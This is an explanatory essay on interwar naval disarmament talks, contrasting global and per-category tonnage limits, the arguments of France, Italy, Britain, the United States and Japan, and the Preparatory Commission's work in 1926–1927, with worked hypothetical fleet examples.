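# Global versus category tonnage in interwar naval disarmament negotiations

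## What did a limit on total tonnage and a limit by category mean?

Between the two world wars, the leading naval powers tried to limit their fleets by treaty. They measured fleets in tons, and from 1926 to 1936 they disagreed about how to apply a tonnage limit. France and Italy wanted one limit for a state's whole fleet, which the state could divide among ship types as it chose. Diplomats called this global tonnage, or total tonnage. Britain wanted limits by category, with a separate ceiling for each type of ship. The choice mattered because 300,000 tons of cruisers and 300,000 tons of submarines do very different things in a war, and a neighbour has to prepare for them differently.

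### The ships

Five types of warship come up throughout the negotiations. Hansard (1927), the record of debates in the British Parliament, reproduces a table from that year in which the British government described each type. A capital ship was a battleship or battlecruiser, with as much gunpower, armour and mobility as a builder could practically put into one hull; the battlecruiser gave up some guns and armour for speed. An aircraft carrier was a moving base for aircraft. A cruiser was a medium-sized, fast ship with moderate guns and armour. A destroyer was small and very fast, and relied mainly on torpedoes, but its guns were good enough to fight other destroyers. A submarine could operate unseen, attack by surprise and avoid battle with a stronger force.

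Cruisers caused the most trouble, partly because they had so many uses. By the First World War, the cruiser was mainly a scout for the battle fleet, but it could also raid merchant shipping, guard convoys, and lay or sweep mines (Fanning, 1994, *Peace and Disarmament*). Most cruisers displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons. Negotiators later divided them by gun calibre (the width of the bore) into heavy cruisers, with guns above 6.1 inches and up to 8 inches, and light cruisers, with guns of 6.1 inches or less.

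Warship types differed greatly in size. The British table proposed a maximum of 1,400 tons for an ordinary destroyer and 1,600 tons for a large submarine, while the biggest battlecruiser afloat, HMS *Hood*, displaced 41,200 tons. A navy could have 25 of those destroyers or 21 of those submarines for the tonnage of one 35,000-ton battleship.

Tonnage in the treaties meant standard displacement, the weight of the ship complete and ready for sea, with crew, guns, ammunition and stores on board, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. A navy that needed to cover long distances therefore counted the weight of its fuel tanks toward its limit, but not the fuel in them.

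According to Fanning, the American delegates who first proposed tonnage as the measure thought it the simplest one available, since a ship's guns, age, speed and armour usually correlated with its tonnage. Tonnage is a reasonable way to compare two battleships, but much less so to compare one 10,000-ton cruiser with ten 1,000-ton submarines, which a global limit treats as equal.

### What the Washington treaty limited

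Everyone started from the treaty that the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed at Washington on 6 February 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets tonnage totals for only two types of ship. The last column below divides each capital-ship total by 35,000 tons, the most the treaty allowed for a single capital ship.

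| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships of maximum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 9 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 5 |

The capital-ship figures were ceilings on replacement tonnage, so they described the fleets the five powers would end up with. The powers began with lists of named ships they could keep. Britain's list came to 580,450 tons, and would fall to 558,950 once two new battleships replaced four old ones. With a few exceptions, no power could lay down a new capital ship until November 1931.

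The Washington Treaty already limited battleships and aircraft carriers by category. A power that did not use its full battleship allowance could not put the remaining tonnage into carriers.

Negotiators grouped cruisers, destroyers and submarines together as auxiliary vessels. There was no limit on their total tonnage, so a government could build as many as it could pay for. The only limits were on individual ships, which could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry a gun above 8 inches.

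The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, had wanted to limit auxiliary vessels too. But the French insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, Fanning writes, and the British then felt unable to limit cruisers and destroyers, their main defence against submarines. Hughes settled for the limit per ship. In practice, one country's ceiling for destroyers depended on another country's ceiling for submarines, although the formulas below treat the ceiling for each type as if negotiators could set it separately.

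### Three ways to write the limit

A navy has several types of ship, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The tonnage it builds in type i is xᵢ, the total tonnage a treaty allows is T, and the ceiling on type i is cᵢ.

Under the **global rule**, only the sum counts:

Σ xᵢ ≤ T

Under the **category rule**, every type has to stay under its own ceiling:

xᵢ ≤ cᵢ for every i

The **mixed rule** keeps the ceilings but lets a state exceed one of them by a set percentage p, provided that the fleet as a whole does not grow:

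Σ xᵢ ≤ Σ cᵢ, and xᵢ ≤ (1 + p) cᵢ for every i

A transfer means using tonnage allowed for one ship type to build another, with an equal reduction in the first. The first half of the mixed rule, the limit on total tonnage, makes this reduction necessary. A state that has used its whole allowance and wants more submarines must give up the same tonnage of another type.

The other two rules are extreme cases of the mixed rule. When p is zero, the mixed rule becomes the category rule. When p is large enough that the ceilings no longer restrict any category, it becomes the global rule, with T equal to the sum of the cᵢ.

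A hypothetical navy shows how far apart the ends are. It has 150,000 tons of cruisers, 100,000 tons of destroyers and 50,000 tons of submarines, 300,000 tons in all. A cruiser weighs 10,000 tons, a destroyer 1,250 and a submarine 1,000. Here p is 10 per cent, the figure in a French compromise plan of January 1930, as reported in Auckland Star's *Naval Limitation* (1930). The table shows the largest number of each type that the rule would let the navy own if it maximized one type at a time.

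| Type | Category rule | 10 per cent transfer | Global rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | 15 | 16 | 30 |
| Destroyers | 80 | 88 | 240 |
| Submarines | 50 | 55 | 300 |

To build the five extra submarines in the middle column, the navy has to give up 5,000 tons elsewhere, which is four destroyers. If it gives up a cruiser instead, it has to give up a whole one, which leaves 5,000 tons that it cannot put into submarines but could put into destroyers.

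Under the global rule, a rival knows the total tonnage of the other fleet but very little about its composition. It has to consider 30 cruisers, 240 destroyers or 300 submarines, and the ships that beat one of these fleets may be useless against another. A rough way to measure this problem is to add up the largest tonnage the navy could build in each type. Under the global rule, the total for the three types is 900,000 tons, although the navy can own only 300,000. Under the category rule, it is exactly 300,000 tons, or 330,000 with a 10 per cent transfer. A writer in The Spectator (1930) had this problem in mind when he called the French proposal "a slippery eel".

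The figure of 300 submarines exaggerates the danger, because no navy scraps all its cruisers at once. A better estimate assumes that the navy builds submarines only to replace ships that wear out. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) gives standard lifetimes of 20 years for a modern cruiser, 16 for a destroyer and 13 for a submarine. If the ages of the ships are evenly spread, about 17,600 tons of the invented navy wear out each year. If all the replacement tonnage goes into submarines, the navy has about 119 of them after five years, up from 50, and still has 11 cruisers and 55 destroyers.

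So a rival should plan to face about 119 submarines in five years under the global rule, compared with 55 with the transfer and 50 under the category rule. The global figure is far below 300 but still more than double what the rival faces today. Notice before work starts on each submarine would help by giving the rival time to respond. The 1930 draft required notice before a state used transferred tonnage.

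If the owner comes to fear an attack on its coast, it may want to give up three cruisers for 30 more submarines, keeping its total tonnage the same. The global rule allows the full exchange, the 10 per cent transfer allows five of the 30 submarines, and the category rule allows none. If the owner leaves the three cruisers unbuilt anyway under the category rule, it simply has a smaller navy. Category limits therefore prevent the owner from changing its mind after signing, whether because a new weapon has appeared or because it has a new enemy. A state also gains nothing from a generous ceiling on a type of ship it never wanted.

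The Manawatu Times' *Britain Proposes Numerical Limit* (1927) reported both complaints from a single debate in Geneva in April 1927. One argument was that if states did not know what the others were building, competition was inevitable and surprises were possible. The French delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, replied that France wanted to decide for itself about its smaller ships, according to its own needs.

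Two details can move a mixed rule much closer to either end of the scale. The first is the tonnage from which the percentage is calculated. The formula above uses the ceiling of the type being increased, so 10 per cent allows 5,000 extra tons of submarines. Ten per cent of the cruiser ceiling would allow 15,000 extra tons, for a total of 65 submarines, and 10 per cent of the whole navy would allow 30,000, for a total of 80. The *Auckland Star*'s account of the French plan mentions only "a certain agreed percentage" moving from one category to another, which fits more than one of these readings.

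The number of categories also matters. If a treaty puts the invented navy's cruisers and destroyers into one class of surface ships with a ceiling of 250,000 tons, the navy may own 200 destroyers instead of 80, even without a transfer clause, while its submarines stay at 50. Negotiators could therefore concede considerable freedom and still call the result a limit by category. The League of Nations draft allows this. It defines cruisers and destroyers separately but also offers an alternative class of "light surface vessels" that covers both, divided only by gun size.

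### Limits on the fleet and limits on the ship

All three rules are quantitative limits, which cap how much a state may own, in tons or number of ships. A qualitative limit caps the size or guns of each ship. The Washington treaty set both kinds for capital ships (the totals in the table, plus 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns for each ship) and for carriers (the totals, plus 27,000 tons and 8-inch guns for each ship, with an allowance for two larger ships). For auxiliary vessels it set only qualitative limits.

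A navy can build any number of 10,000-ton cruisers if a treaty limits only the size of individual ships (a qualitative limit). If the treaty instead limits only total tonnage (a quantitative limit), a navy could put 300,000 tons into a few ships so large that no other navy's ships could fight them.

The limit on a ship's size also interacts with the limit on its category's total tonnage, so an argument about the size of cruisers was always partly an argument about their number. In their 1927 table the British proposed to lower the maximum for a cruiser from 10,000 tons to 7,500, and its guns from 8 inches to 6. Under that proposal, the invented navy could divide its 150,000 tons of cruisers into 20 ships of the largest size instead of 15, but each ship would be weaker.

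Qualitative limits also marked where one category ended and the next began. The Washington Treaty defined a capital ship as any warship other than a carrier that exceeded 10,000 tons or had a gun above 8 inches. The same figures capped the cruiser, so a cruiser that exceeded either limit counted as a capital ship under the treaty.

Thresholds like this encourage navies to build ships just below them. The Washington definition of an aircraft carrier covered only ships above 10,000 tons, so a smaller carrier did not count towards the carrier total or, as an auxiliary vessel, towards any other. The League of Nations draft of 1930 closed that gap by defining carriers "whatever their displacement". The British table of 1927 shows how complicated the definitions could get. A ship of more than 7,500 tons with guns above 6 inches and a flight deck would have counted as a battleship, a battlecruiser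 or an armoured coast-defence vessel. With 6-inch guns, the same ship would have counted as a carrier, unless it exceeded 25,000 tons, which would have made it a battleship or battlecruiser.

This is a disadvantage of the category rule compared with the global one. Under a global limit, states still have to agree which ships count (the 1930 draft, for example, exempted surface warships of 600 tons and under), but they don't have to settle whether a given ship is a large destroyer or a small cruiser. Under a category limit they do, and a state that dislikes its ceiling has good reason to dispute the classification.

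### The Preparatory Commission

Most of the early argument took place in the Preparatory Commission for the Disarmament Conference. The Council of the League of Nations, the League's executive body, set it up on 12 December 1925 to prepare a general conference on land, sea and air forces. The invitation to the United States, preserved in *The Chargé in Switzerland (Winslow) to the Secretary of State* (Winslow, 1925), includes among its subjects the forms that a limit on each kind of force might take, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. That item opened the question of tonnage. The Council hoped for a first meeting in February 1926, but the first session ran from 18 to 26 May, according to a catalogue entry in The Online Books Page's *More about Preparatory Commission for the Disarmament Conference*.

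The member governments sent naval and military experts along with their diplomats. The Council's member states had seats, and the Council invited others, including three that Hansard (1925) lists as outside the League: Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. The nineteen states that a British minister named to Parliament a year later, in Hansard's *Disarmament Conference Preparatory*, include all five Washington powers but not the Soviet Union. The other fourteen were Argentina, Belgium, Bulgaria, Chile, China, Colombia, Czechoslovakia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, El Salvador and the Kingdom of the Serbs, Croats and Slovenes. None of the fourteen had signed the Washington treaty, and most had small navies or hardly any, so the commission needed a rule that both Finland and Britain could accept.

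## Why did France and Italy want one total, and Britain a limit for each ship type?

The Preparatory Commission had been at work for most of a year when the American president, Calvin Coolidge, tried to speed up its naval work. On 10 February 1927, he wrote in *Special Message to Congress on Naval Armament Limitation Negotiations* (1927) that his ambassadors were asking Britain, France, Italy and Japan to negotiate at Geneva on the ship types that the Washington treaty had left out. Britain and Japan accepted, but France and Italy refused. The governments gave most of their reasons for wanting one total or separate limits in their replies and in the commission's debates that April.

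### Each state knows its own needs

The French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, answered on 15 February. *The Ambassador in France (Herrick) to the Secretary of State* contains the full translation that Myron Herrick, the American ambassador in Paris, cabled to Washington. Briand wrote that France took only a defensive interest in armaments, and that at sea it had to protect its coasts and shipping routes. He therefore argued that each power should receive "a global tonnage that it remains free to divide" according to its needs.

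Briand did not say which ships France would choose. According to *Disarmament* (1927), in the British magazine The Spectator, France had no use for large, long-range ships and wanted a strong flotilla of submarines and destroyers. The French argued that this proved their peaceful intentions, since such ships could not carry a war into distant waters.

The choice made sense for a navy with a third of Britain's battleship tonnage. A navy that far behind is better off buying ships that a battle fleet has trouble fighting than buying a third of its rival's tonnage in every ship type.

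The Spectator objected that the French plan meant no disarmament and might let tonnage grow, because France would fill its total with small craft. It also feared that Britain would run short of ships to police the empire. Both complaints are about the size of the total. Generous category limits would let the French fleet grow just as much, and a total equal to the existing British fleet would not require Britain to give up any ships.

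The better British answer was that a short-range flotilla could do great harm near its own coast. A submarine that cannot cross an ocean can still sink merchant ships in the English Channel. The Taranaki Daily News's *WORLD SEA POWER* (1927) reported that Viscount Cecil, the cabinet minister who spoke for Britain at Geneva, told the commission on 6 April that Britain would starve if its seaborne trade stopped.

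According to Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991), Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's leading authority on arms limitation, did not accept that weapons were offensive or defensive by nature. He was arguing against the British campaign to abolish submarines, but his point applies equally to the French claim that they were harmless.

A submarine at Cherbourg protected the French coast and also threatened British trade, so the more submarines France had, the more destroyers Britain needed. At a press conference on 1 March, Coolidge recalled that this had stopped Britain from accepting a limit on its anti-submarine vessels at Washington (*Excerpts of the President's News Conference*, 1927). He therefore doubted that Britain, Japan and the United States could reach an agreement without France. Briand's principle treats each state's needs as its own business,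 but France's submarines plainly affected what Britain needed.

### Armies, navies and air forces together

Briand attached a further condition. Nobody could limit navies, he wrote, without considering the solutions proposed for land and air forces.

The French draft convention proposed to limit the number of men in navies as well as in armies. Cecil opened the debate on 6 April by opposing this. He argued that a limit on ships would automatically limit crews, and that a navy gained nothing from having more men than it needed. He then surprised the meeting by refusing to discuss the point further until London sent him new instructions.

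Paul-Boncour argued that military, naval and air strength, coastal defence and expeditionary forces all depended on one another. If a treaty ignored one of them, he said, a state could disguise soldiers as something else. He pointed out that sailors had fought ashore as landing parties in the war, as well as crewing ships. The American and Japanese delegates supported Cecil, and the German and Swedish delegates supported Paul-Boncour.

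Cecil was right about fighting at sea, since doubling a cruiser's crew does not make it a better cruiser. But he did not address the French worry about men who left their ships. Britain soon conceded the point, and by June Cecil was reporting agreement to limit naval and air personnel as well as soldiers.

France's wider argument was about the risk of invasion. According to a press report headed *NAVAL ARMAMENTS*, the Paris newspaper *Le Temps* considered Coolidge's proposals those of a country with no fear of invasion, and wanted negotiators to consider population, industry and geography too. France relied on its army for safety, and settling naval limits separately would leave it less to bargain with when the talks turned to land forces.

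Linking naval limits to land and air limits would also have delayed agreement on ships until governments agreed on army reserves and aircraft. The Spectator compared the attempt to writing a single set of rules for cricket, football and golf.

Even if Briand was right about the link, it does not favour a global tonnage over category limits, because a convention could cover armies, navies and air forces together and still set a ceiling for each type of ship. France held both positions, but they rest on different arguments.

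### Every navy or only five?

Briand also objected to Coolidge's choice of negotiators. He wrote that the Washington powers could settle battleships among themselves because practically nobody else had any. But every navy had an interest in cruisers, destroyers and submarines, he argued, and an agreement on these among five governments would prejudge the question for the others.

He appealed to the League's rule that all states, great or small, were equal, and to Article 8 of its Covenant, which made limiting armaments one of the League's duties. A conference at Rome in 1924 had tried and failed to persuade naval powers outside the Washington treaty to adopt its principles for battleships. He saw no reason why those powers should be more willing to accept decisions about the smaller ships that mattered most to them.

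The Americans answered that they were not bypassing the League. Coolidge told reporters that it was not quite correct to speak of a new conference, because the talks would take place within an existing body (Coolidge Foundation, *Press Conference, February 11, 1927*, 1927). A month later the American government added that any suitable step by the large naval powers could only make the commission's task easier (State Department, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Herrick)*).

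Briand was right that destroyers and submarines concerned far more states than battleships did. A single total also suited many of those states, because a navy with six torpedo boats and a coastguard cutter has no use for five categories. But the great powers could have kept categories for themselves, and on 6 April the Swedish delegate suggested a total for every state and categories for the largest.

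### Cecil's case: how many ships of each type?

Cecil wanted an agreement that would prevent competition, make every navy's strength public and remove what he called "the surprise element". He told the commission that the number of ships mattered more than their tonnage, and that the only effective measure was to fix the number of ships in each category. He did not think a tonnage limit could achieve his aims, even one set for each category.

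His emphasis on numbers makes sense for a country that depended on imports. Even a large cruiser can guard only one convoy at a time, and twenty small raiders can threaten more routes than ten big ones. Britain's reply to Coolidge, forwarded in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Houghton) to the Secretary of State*, rested on the same concerns, citing the empire's geography, the length of its communications and the need to protect its food supplies.

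Limiting only the number of ships would give every navy a reason to make each one as large as possible, so Cecil asked for limits on size and guns as well. According to his own summary in *Headway*, the journal of a British society that supported the League (League of Nations Union, 1927), Britain wanted a ceiling on total tonnage and, within each category, limits on the number of ships, the size of each ship and the calibre of its guns.

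Smaller cruisers were also cheaper. The same issue of *Headway* reported that a 10,000-ton cruiser cost £2,140,000 to build and £215,000 a year to maintain, while a 6,000-ton cruiser cost £1,150,000 and £150,000. For the price of ten large cruisers, Britain could build eighteen small ones. This was attractive only if other navies also agreed to build small ones, since a 6,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would be at a serious disadvantage against a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns.

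According to Cecil's summary, France responded to the concern about surprise by proposing that each state declare its building plans by category. A state could change the distribution later if it gave the League a year's notice, so rivals would know what was coming but could not veto it.

### Does building time remove the surprise?

Warships take years to build, which weakens Cecil's argument. The Washington treaty let a navy start a replacement battleship seventeen years after completing the old one, and retire the old one at twenty, so its drafters allowed about three years for construction. The 1930 naval treaty allowed three years for replacement cruisers and submarines, and two for destroyers.

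Actual ships could take longer. Britain laid down the battleship *Nelson* in December 1922 and commissioned it in 1927. The submarine *Oberon* took from March 1924 to August 1927, and the destroyer *Amazon* from January 1925 to May 1927, though both were prototypes and probably took longer to build than later ships of the same kind. Wartime yards could build faster. In 1918 the American destroyer *Ward* entered commission ten weeks after its keel was laid. But a peacetime treaty could do little about wartime building, whichever way it limited tonnage.

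Suppose a navy begins a group of new ships that take b years to build, after giving n years' notice. Its rival takes d years to find out, decide and vote the money, and then r years to build its answer. The answer is ready in time if:

d + r ≤ n + b

For submarines answered by destroyers, b is 3 and r is 2. The rival has one year to find out and decide, or two if it gets a year's notice. This is tight but manageable for a government that watches its neighbours' shipyards and reads their budgets.

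When a rival answers battleships with battleships, b and r are equal, so without advance notice any delay leaves the rival behind. In that respect, surprise is a bigger problem for the ships that take longest to build than for those that take least time. It mattered less in practice because battleships were very hard to hide and the Washington treaty already limited them as a category.

Building time also lowers the earlier estimate that the hypothetical navy of 300,000 tons could go from 50 submarines to about 119 in five years. That estimate assumes the new submarines start arriving at once. If the navy spends the first three years completing ships it had already planned, it can switch only the last two years of replacements to submarines.

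| Five years after the decision | Submarines |
|---|---|
| Global rule, new submarines arrive at once | 119 |
| Global rule, three years to build | 77 or 78 |
| Global rule, three years to build and one year's notice | 64 |
| 10 per cent transfer | 55 |
| Category rule | 50 |

Over five years, the French offer to give notice removes most of the difference between the global rule and a 10 per cent transfer. The effect is temporary, because the navy still reaches 119 submarines, though in nine years instead of five.

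So the French had a good answer to the concern about surprise but a weaker one to the concern about competition. A government given notice knows what its neighbour will build, but if the neighbour plans 60 more submarines, the government still has to pay for ships to fight them. It may also have to scrap other ships to stay within its own total. Category limits spare both sides that expense, provided that both comply.

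The British could hardly object that a state might give false notice. Many continental governments wanted an international body to supervise the treaty, but Cecil opposed this, reporting the British view, shared by the United States, that supervision would not work without good faith and would be unnecessary with it. If a government trusts its neighbour to keep to 50 submarines without inspection, it has little reason to distrust that neighbour's notice that it will build ten more.

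### Leaving the Washington settlement alone

Britain's other main objection was that a global total would undo what the powers had already agreed. As early as July 1926, the First Lord of the Admiralty, William Bridgeman, was asked in Parliament about a decision by the commission's naval experts to compare fleets by tonnage alone. He agreed that it conflicted with the principles of the Washington treaty (Hansard, 1926).

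Cecil made the same case in the exchange of 12 April 1927, arguing that the Washington settlement was working smoothly and that the French proposals "opened a wide door to competition" in the size and gun-power of ships (Auckland Star, *GENEVA DISCUSSIONS*, 1927).

Paul-Boncour answered that the Washington treaty was the reason France needed its freedom. He argued that France had accepted "a great disproportion" in that treaty and could not also accept a limit on how it used its tonnage in the remaining classes, because its security might depend on that tonnage.

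Paul-Boncour's answer was narrower than Briand's note, which had asked for one tonnage that a power could divide as it liked. On its face, that covered the whole fleet, including battleships. France could then have used its 60,000-ton allowance for aircraft carriers to build a sixth battleship of 35,000 tons, and Cecil would have been right that the Washington settlement was in danger. But Paul-Boncour claimed freedom only in "the remaining classes". He would have kept the battleship and carrier limits and applied the French total to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

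Cecil's complaint about size and guns has a similar weakness. The Washington treaty already limited the size and guns of the five powers' cruisers, and a global total could have worked alongside those limits. A global total would have left states outside the treaty free to exceed them, but those states were already free to do so.

The settlement he defended had also shifted competition to other types of ship. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Ernest May recalls the Oxford political scientist Hedley Bull's argument that the limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on alternatives, especially aircraft carriers and submarines. Limiting some categories but not others gave navies a reason to spend more on the unlimited ones. This was a good argument for limiting the auxiliary vessels, but it did not favour either a single total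 or a limit for each type.

### Did separate limits favour balanced fleets?

Briand complained that the American method would preserve the existing situation instead of working out what each state needed for its security. That is a fair description of applying the Washington ratios to every type of ship. The General Board, a panel of senior officers who advised the US Navy, wanted to do this for the three largest navies, with a ratio of 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan.

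France and Italy were each allowed a third of Britain's battleship tonnage. Suppose the 300,000-ton navy from the earlier example has a smaller neighbour that wants mostly submarines, but is given a third of the larger navy's limit for each ship type.

| Type | What the neighbour wants (tons) | A third of the larger navy's ceiling (tons) | What it builds (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | 20,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
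| Destroyers | 30,000 | 33,300 | 30,000 |
| Submarines | 50,000 | 16,700 | 16,700 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 66,700 |

Both columns of allowances add up to 100,000 tons, but the neighbour ends up with a third less than it could have had, unless it pays for extra cruisers it doesn't need. The larger navy loses nothing, because its ceilings match the fleet it already has. The allowances set a ratio of one to three, but the ratio between the actual fleets is two to nine.

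A uniform ratio would have suited France badly, because it had demanded 90,000 tons of submarines at Washington. If France were limited to a third of the British figure, it could have had that much only if Britain were allowed 270,000 tons of submarines, a type of ship Britain wanted to abolish.

The uniform ratio causes this problem. If the treaty had given the neighbour ceilings of 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000 tons, the neighbour could have built exactly the fleet it wanted, at full size, under the category rule. It would still have lost the freedom to change the mix of ships later, which Paul-Boncour also wanted to keep.

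The American government tried to reassure France on this point. In its reply of March 1927, it said that it had no preconceived ratio for French tonnage and that each power could take whatever position it thought best for its own protection. Italy received the same assurance, according to a newspaper report headed *TO FRANCE AND ITALY*. French officials had reason to be sceptical, because the only naval treaty in force used the same ratio, or nearly the same, for both of the ship types it limited, and Britain had just offered to consider extending the Washington ratios to other classes.

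### What Italy argued for itself

Cecil correctly named France and Italy as states that at first would accept only a limit on total tonnage. But Italy's reasons differed from France's, and the two disagreed on some points.

Italy replied to Coolidge on 21 February that its naval budget of 300 million lire a year showed it had no far-reaching building programme. It added that its position in the Mediterranean was unfavourable, and that it had lines of communication and four important colonies to protect. A newspaper summary headed *ARMAMENTS* reports both points. Italy also argued that limitation would be useful only if it were universal, and that it could not safely accept a naval limit when its forces were already too small for its defence, as Grey River Argus' *ITALY'S ATTITUDE* (1927) reported.

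Italy's demand for universal limits and its appeal to the failure of the 1924 talks in Rome closely matched Briand's reply. But the Italian arguments put little emphasis on France's central point, that each country should be free to divide its total tonnage among ship types.

In private the Italians talked mostly about France. Dino Grandi, the under-secretary at the foreign ministry, told the American ambassador in Rome that relations with France were extremely delicate. *The Ambassador in Italy (Fletcher) to the Secretary of State* reports that Italy did not want a new conference to put at risk the prestige it had gained at Washington, where it had won the same tonnage as France in battleships and carriers. According to the telegram, Grandi also expected France to accept the same equality in smaller ships. That is hard to reconcile with his fear of losing prestige, and the paraphrase may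 have dropped a "not".

Cecil understood the Italian position in the same way. He wrote that the Italian delegate had publicly said Italy would accept any reduction, so long as it kept forces as large as those of any other continental power. Taken literally, this would allow a very small Italian navy if the French navy was equally small. That does not fit well with the official complaint that Italy's forces were already insufficient, unless the complaint meant insufficient compared with France's.

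A single total suited Italy because it could claim the same figure as France and then spend what it could afford on the ships it found most useful, without matching France type by type. Italy did not state this reasoning explicitly in its replies, so it is an inference from Italy's interests.

The disagreement between France and Italy became public on 12 April, when the Italian delegate, General de Marinis, called the French draft convention unacceptable because Italy could not discuss dividing its fleet into ships for home defence and ships for the colonies. He was probably thinking again of equality with France, which had a much larger overseas empire and could have used a separate allowance for colonial defence to ask for more ships than Italy. The two governments were still arguing about geography in 1930, when the Italian ambassador in Washington gave the American Secretary of State,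 Henry Stimson, a memorandum on the French claim that France had to defend two seas.

The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, thought Italy might still come to the talks. He told Houghton that the Italians would not like a great conference to go ahead without them, and might at least send an observer if the other powers recognised their special position in the Mediterranean.

### American and Japanese reasons for categories

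The United States wanted parity with Britain in every ship type. A global total would have guaranteed only equal total tonnage, which Britain could have put into cruisers while the Americans kept theirs in battleships. According to Braisted, Jones and the British naval expert, Vice-Admiral Sir Aubrey Smith, fought the French proposal at the commission, and the Japanese opposed it almost as strongly. In April 1929 the American delegate Hugh Gibson was still calling categories the simplest and fairest method, according to a press report headed *NAVAL TONNAGE*.

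American officers had come to this view slowly. In 1925 the General Board had opposed any limit on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It argued that equal warship tonnage would still leave Britain stronger at sea, because Britain had naval bases around the world and five times as many large merchant ships that could be converted into cruisers, and that limiting warships would make those advantages count for more.

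When the board did accept category limits, in 1927, it wanted all cruisers in one category. It rejected any division into large and small, which Britain wanted, because the United States might then have to build smaller ships with a shorter range that did not fit its needs. France made the same argument about its whole fleet, yet the Americans were willing to limit how much of the French navy could be submarines.

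Japan also supported categories, but its delegate, Sato, told the commission on 6 April that he opposed fixing the size of ships within each category. The Manawatu Times did not report his reasons. One may have been that Japan, with three tons for every five of its rivals', wanted each ship to be as powerful as possible. In 1927 it was building or planning eight cruisers with 8-inch guns, the type that Britain hoped to restrict. Japan's prime minister had told the upper house in February that the country needed its present forces to protect its position and rights, according to a report headed *THE NAVAL QUESTION*.

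Sato's version would have weakened the British plan considerably, because Cecil wanted to know how many ships a rival would have. A cruiser ceiling of 150,000 tons with no fixed ship size would have allowed either 15 cruisers of 10,000 tons or 25 of 6,000.

Braisted suggests that the three governments underestimated their differences because they were cooperating so willingly to defend the Washington system. On his way to and from Geneva, Jones stopped in London, where the heads of the Admiralty assured him that they accepted parity with the United States. They also hinted that Britain would need many cruisers, but did not say how many.

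## What did the Preparatory Commission settle in 1926 and 1927?

The Preparatory Commission began arguing over total tonnage and categories nine months before Coolidge's invitation. Its task, as Fanning describes it, was to draft a disarmament convention with blank spaces for a later conference to fill with figures. The conference would limit total tonnage if the naval table had one space for each state, or categories if it had a space for each type of ship.

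Leaving out the figures made compromise harder because neither France nor Britain knew in 1926 what figures would go into the table. The safest course for each was to insist on the form that would hurt it least if the figures turned out badly.

### The experts' vote of 1926

At its first session, in May 1926, the commission referred the technical questions to two sub-committees, as Austen Chamberlain explained in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1927). One of them, Sub-Commission A, had an army, a navy and an air expert from each country. The Americans refused to work through the League's standing committees, so the commission had to reconstitute the group with nearly the same members plus the Americans.

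Cecil told the first session that the number of British cruisers depended mostly on Britain's commitments overseas and hardly at all on foreign navies. He said their number might therefore fall outside the discussion, though governments could agree to make them smaller. Less than a year later, he argued that the only effective measure was to fix the number of ships in each category. These statements are compatible if Britain expected the limits to allow it as many cruisers as it thought it needed. But they gave other governments little reason to hope that category limits would shrink the British cruiser force.

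By early July the naval experts were discussing how to compare one fleet with another. The British delegate, Walter Roberts, called the discussions "tortuous and at times heated". Fanning writes that the French and Italians wanted to compare total tonnage and persuaded a majority to exclude comparison by class of ship. Britain, the United States, Chile and Argentina filed a minority report. Japan did not join them, though it spoke in favour of categories in 1927.

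The Swiss newspaper *Journal de Genève* complained that the majority included Czechoslovakia, which had no navy, and Poland, which had almost none, and that these countries were trying to impose decisions on the British Empire and the United States.

The complaint was fair up to a point. The Washington treaty allotted 61 per cent of battleship tonnage to Britain and the United States and 20 per cent to France and Italy, a difference that a count of countries did not reflect. But France and Italy, which had led the majority, both had substantial navies, and the smaller states had a legitimate interest in the rule because the convention would apply to them too.

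The vote did not bind the minority. Chamberlain told Parliament on 14 July that the experts had to forward all minority reports to the commission (Hansard, 1926). A country that disagreed with the commission's report could then put its case to the disarmament conference, and could still reserve its freedom of action if it lost there.

### A way to compare fleets or a way to limit them?

The experts had voted on a standard of comparison, which measures how much larger one fleet is than another. This differs from a method of limitation, which is a rule about what a state may own. The table below compares the hypothetical navy of 300,000 tons with the neighbour that wanted mostly submarines.

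| Type | Larger navy (tons) | Neighbour (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | 150,000 | 20,000 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Destroyers | 100,000 | 30,000 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Submarines | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Total | 300,000 | 100,000 | 3 to 1 |

A comparison of total tonnage alone shows that the larger navy is three times the size of the smaller one, but not that their submarine forces are equal. A treaty could still give both navies a ceiling for each type of ship. Negotiators could agree on a three-to-one ratio for the whole fleet and then divide each total into categories.

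In practice the two questions were hard to separate. If governments compare fleets by their totals, they will bargain over totals, and a state that has won a certain total will want to divide it among ship types as it likes. Bridgeman had agreed that the decision cut across the principles of the Washington treaty, but he told Parliament that it "dealt only with the methods of comparison" and had no effect on Britain's building programme.

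The French government read much more into it. In February 1927, according to a press report headed *NAVAL LIMITATION*, Briand claimed that the French delegates at Geneva had already won acceptance of both his principles: the link between navies, armies and air forces, and a single tonnage total for each power.

Briand's claim about armies and air forces had some support. The previous July, the Otago Daily Times' *Armaments Question* (1926) had reported that the League's disarmament commission had reaffirmed the French view that land, sea and air armaments were a single problem. But his claim about total tonnage went well beyond what Bridgeman thought the experts had decided. Even if Briand's reading was the better one, the four governments in the minority had not accepted it, and the convention would be worth little without Britain and the United States.

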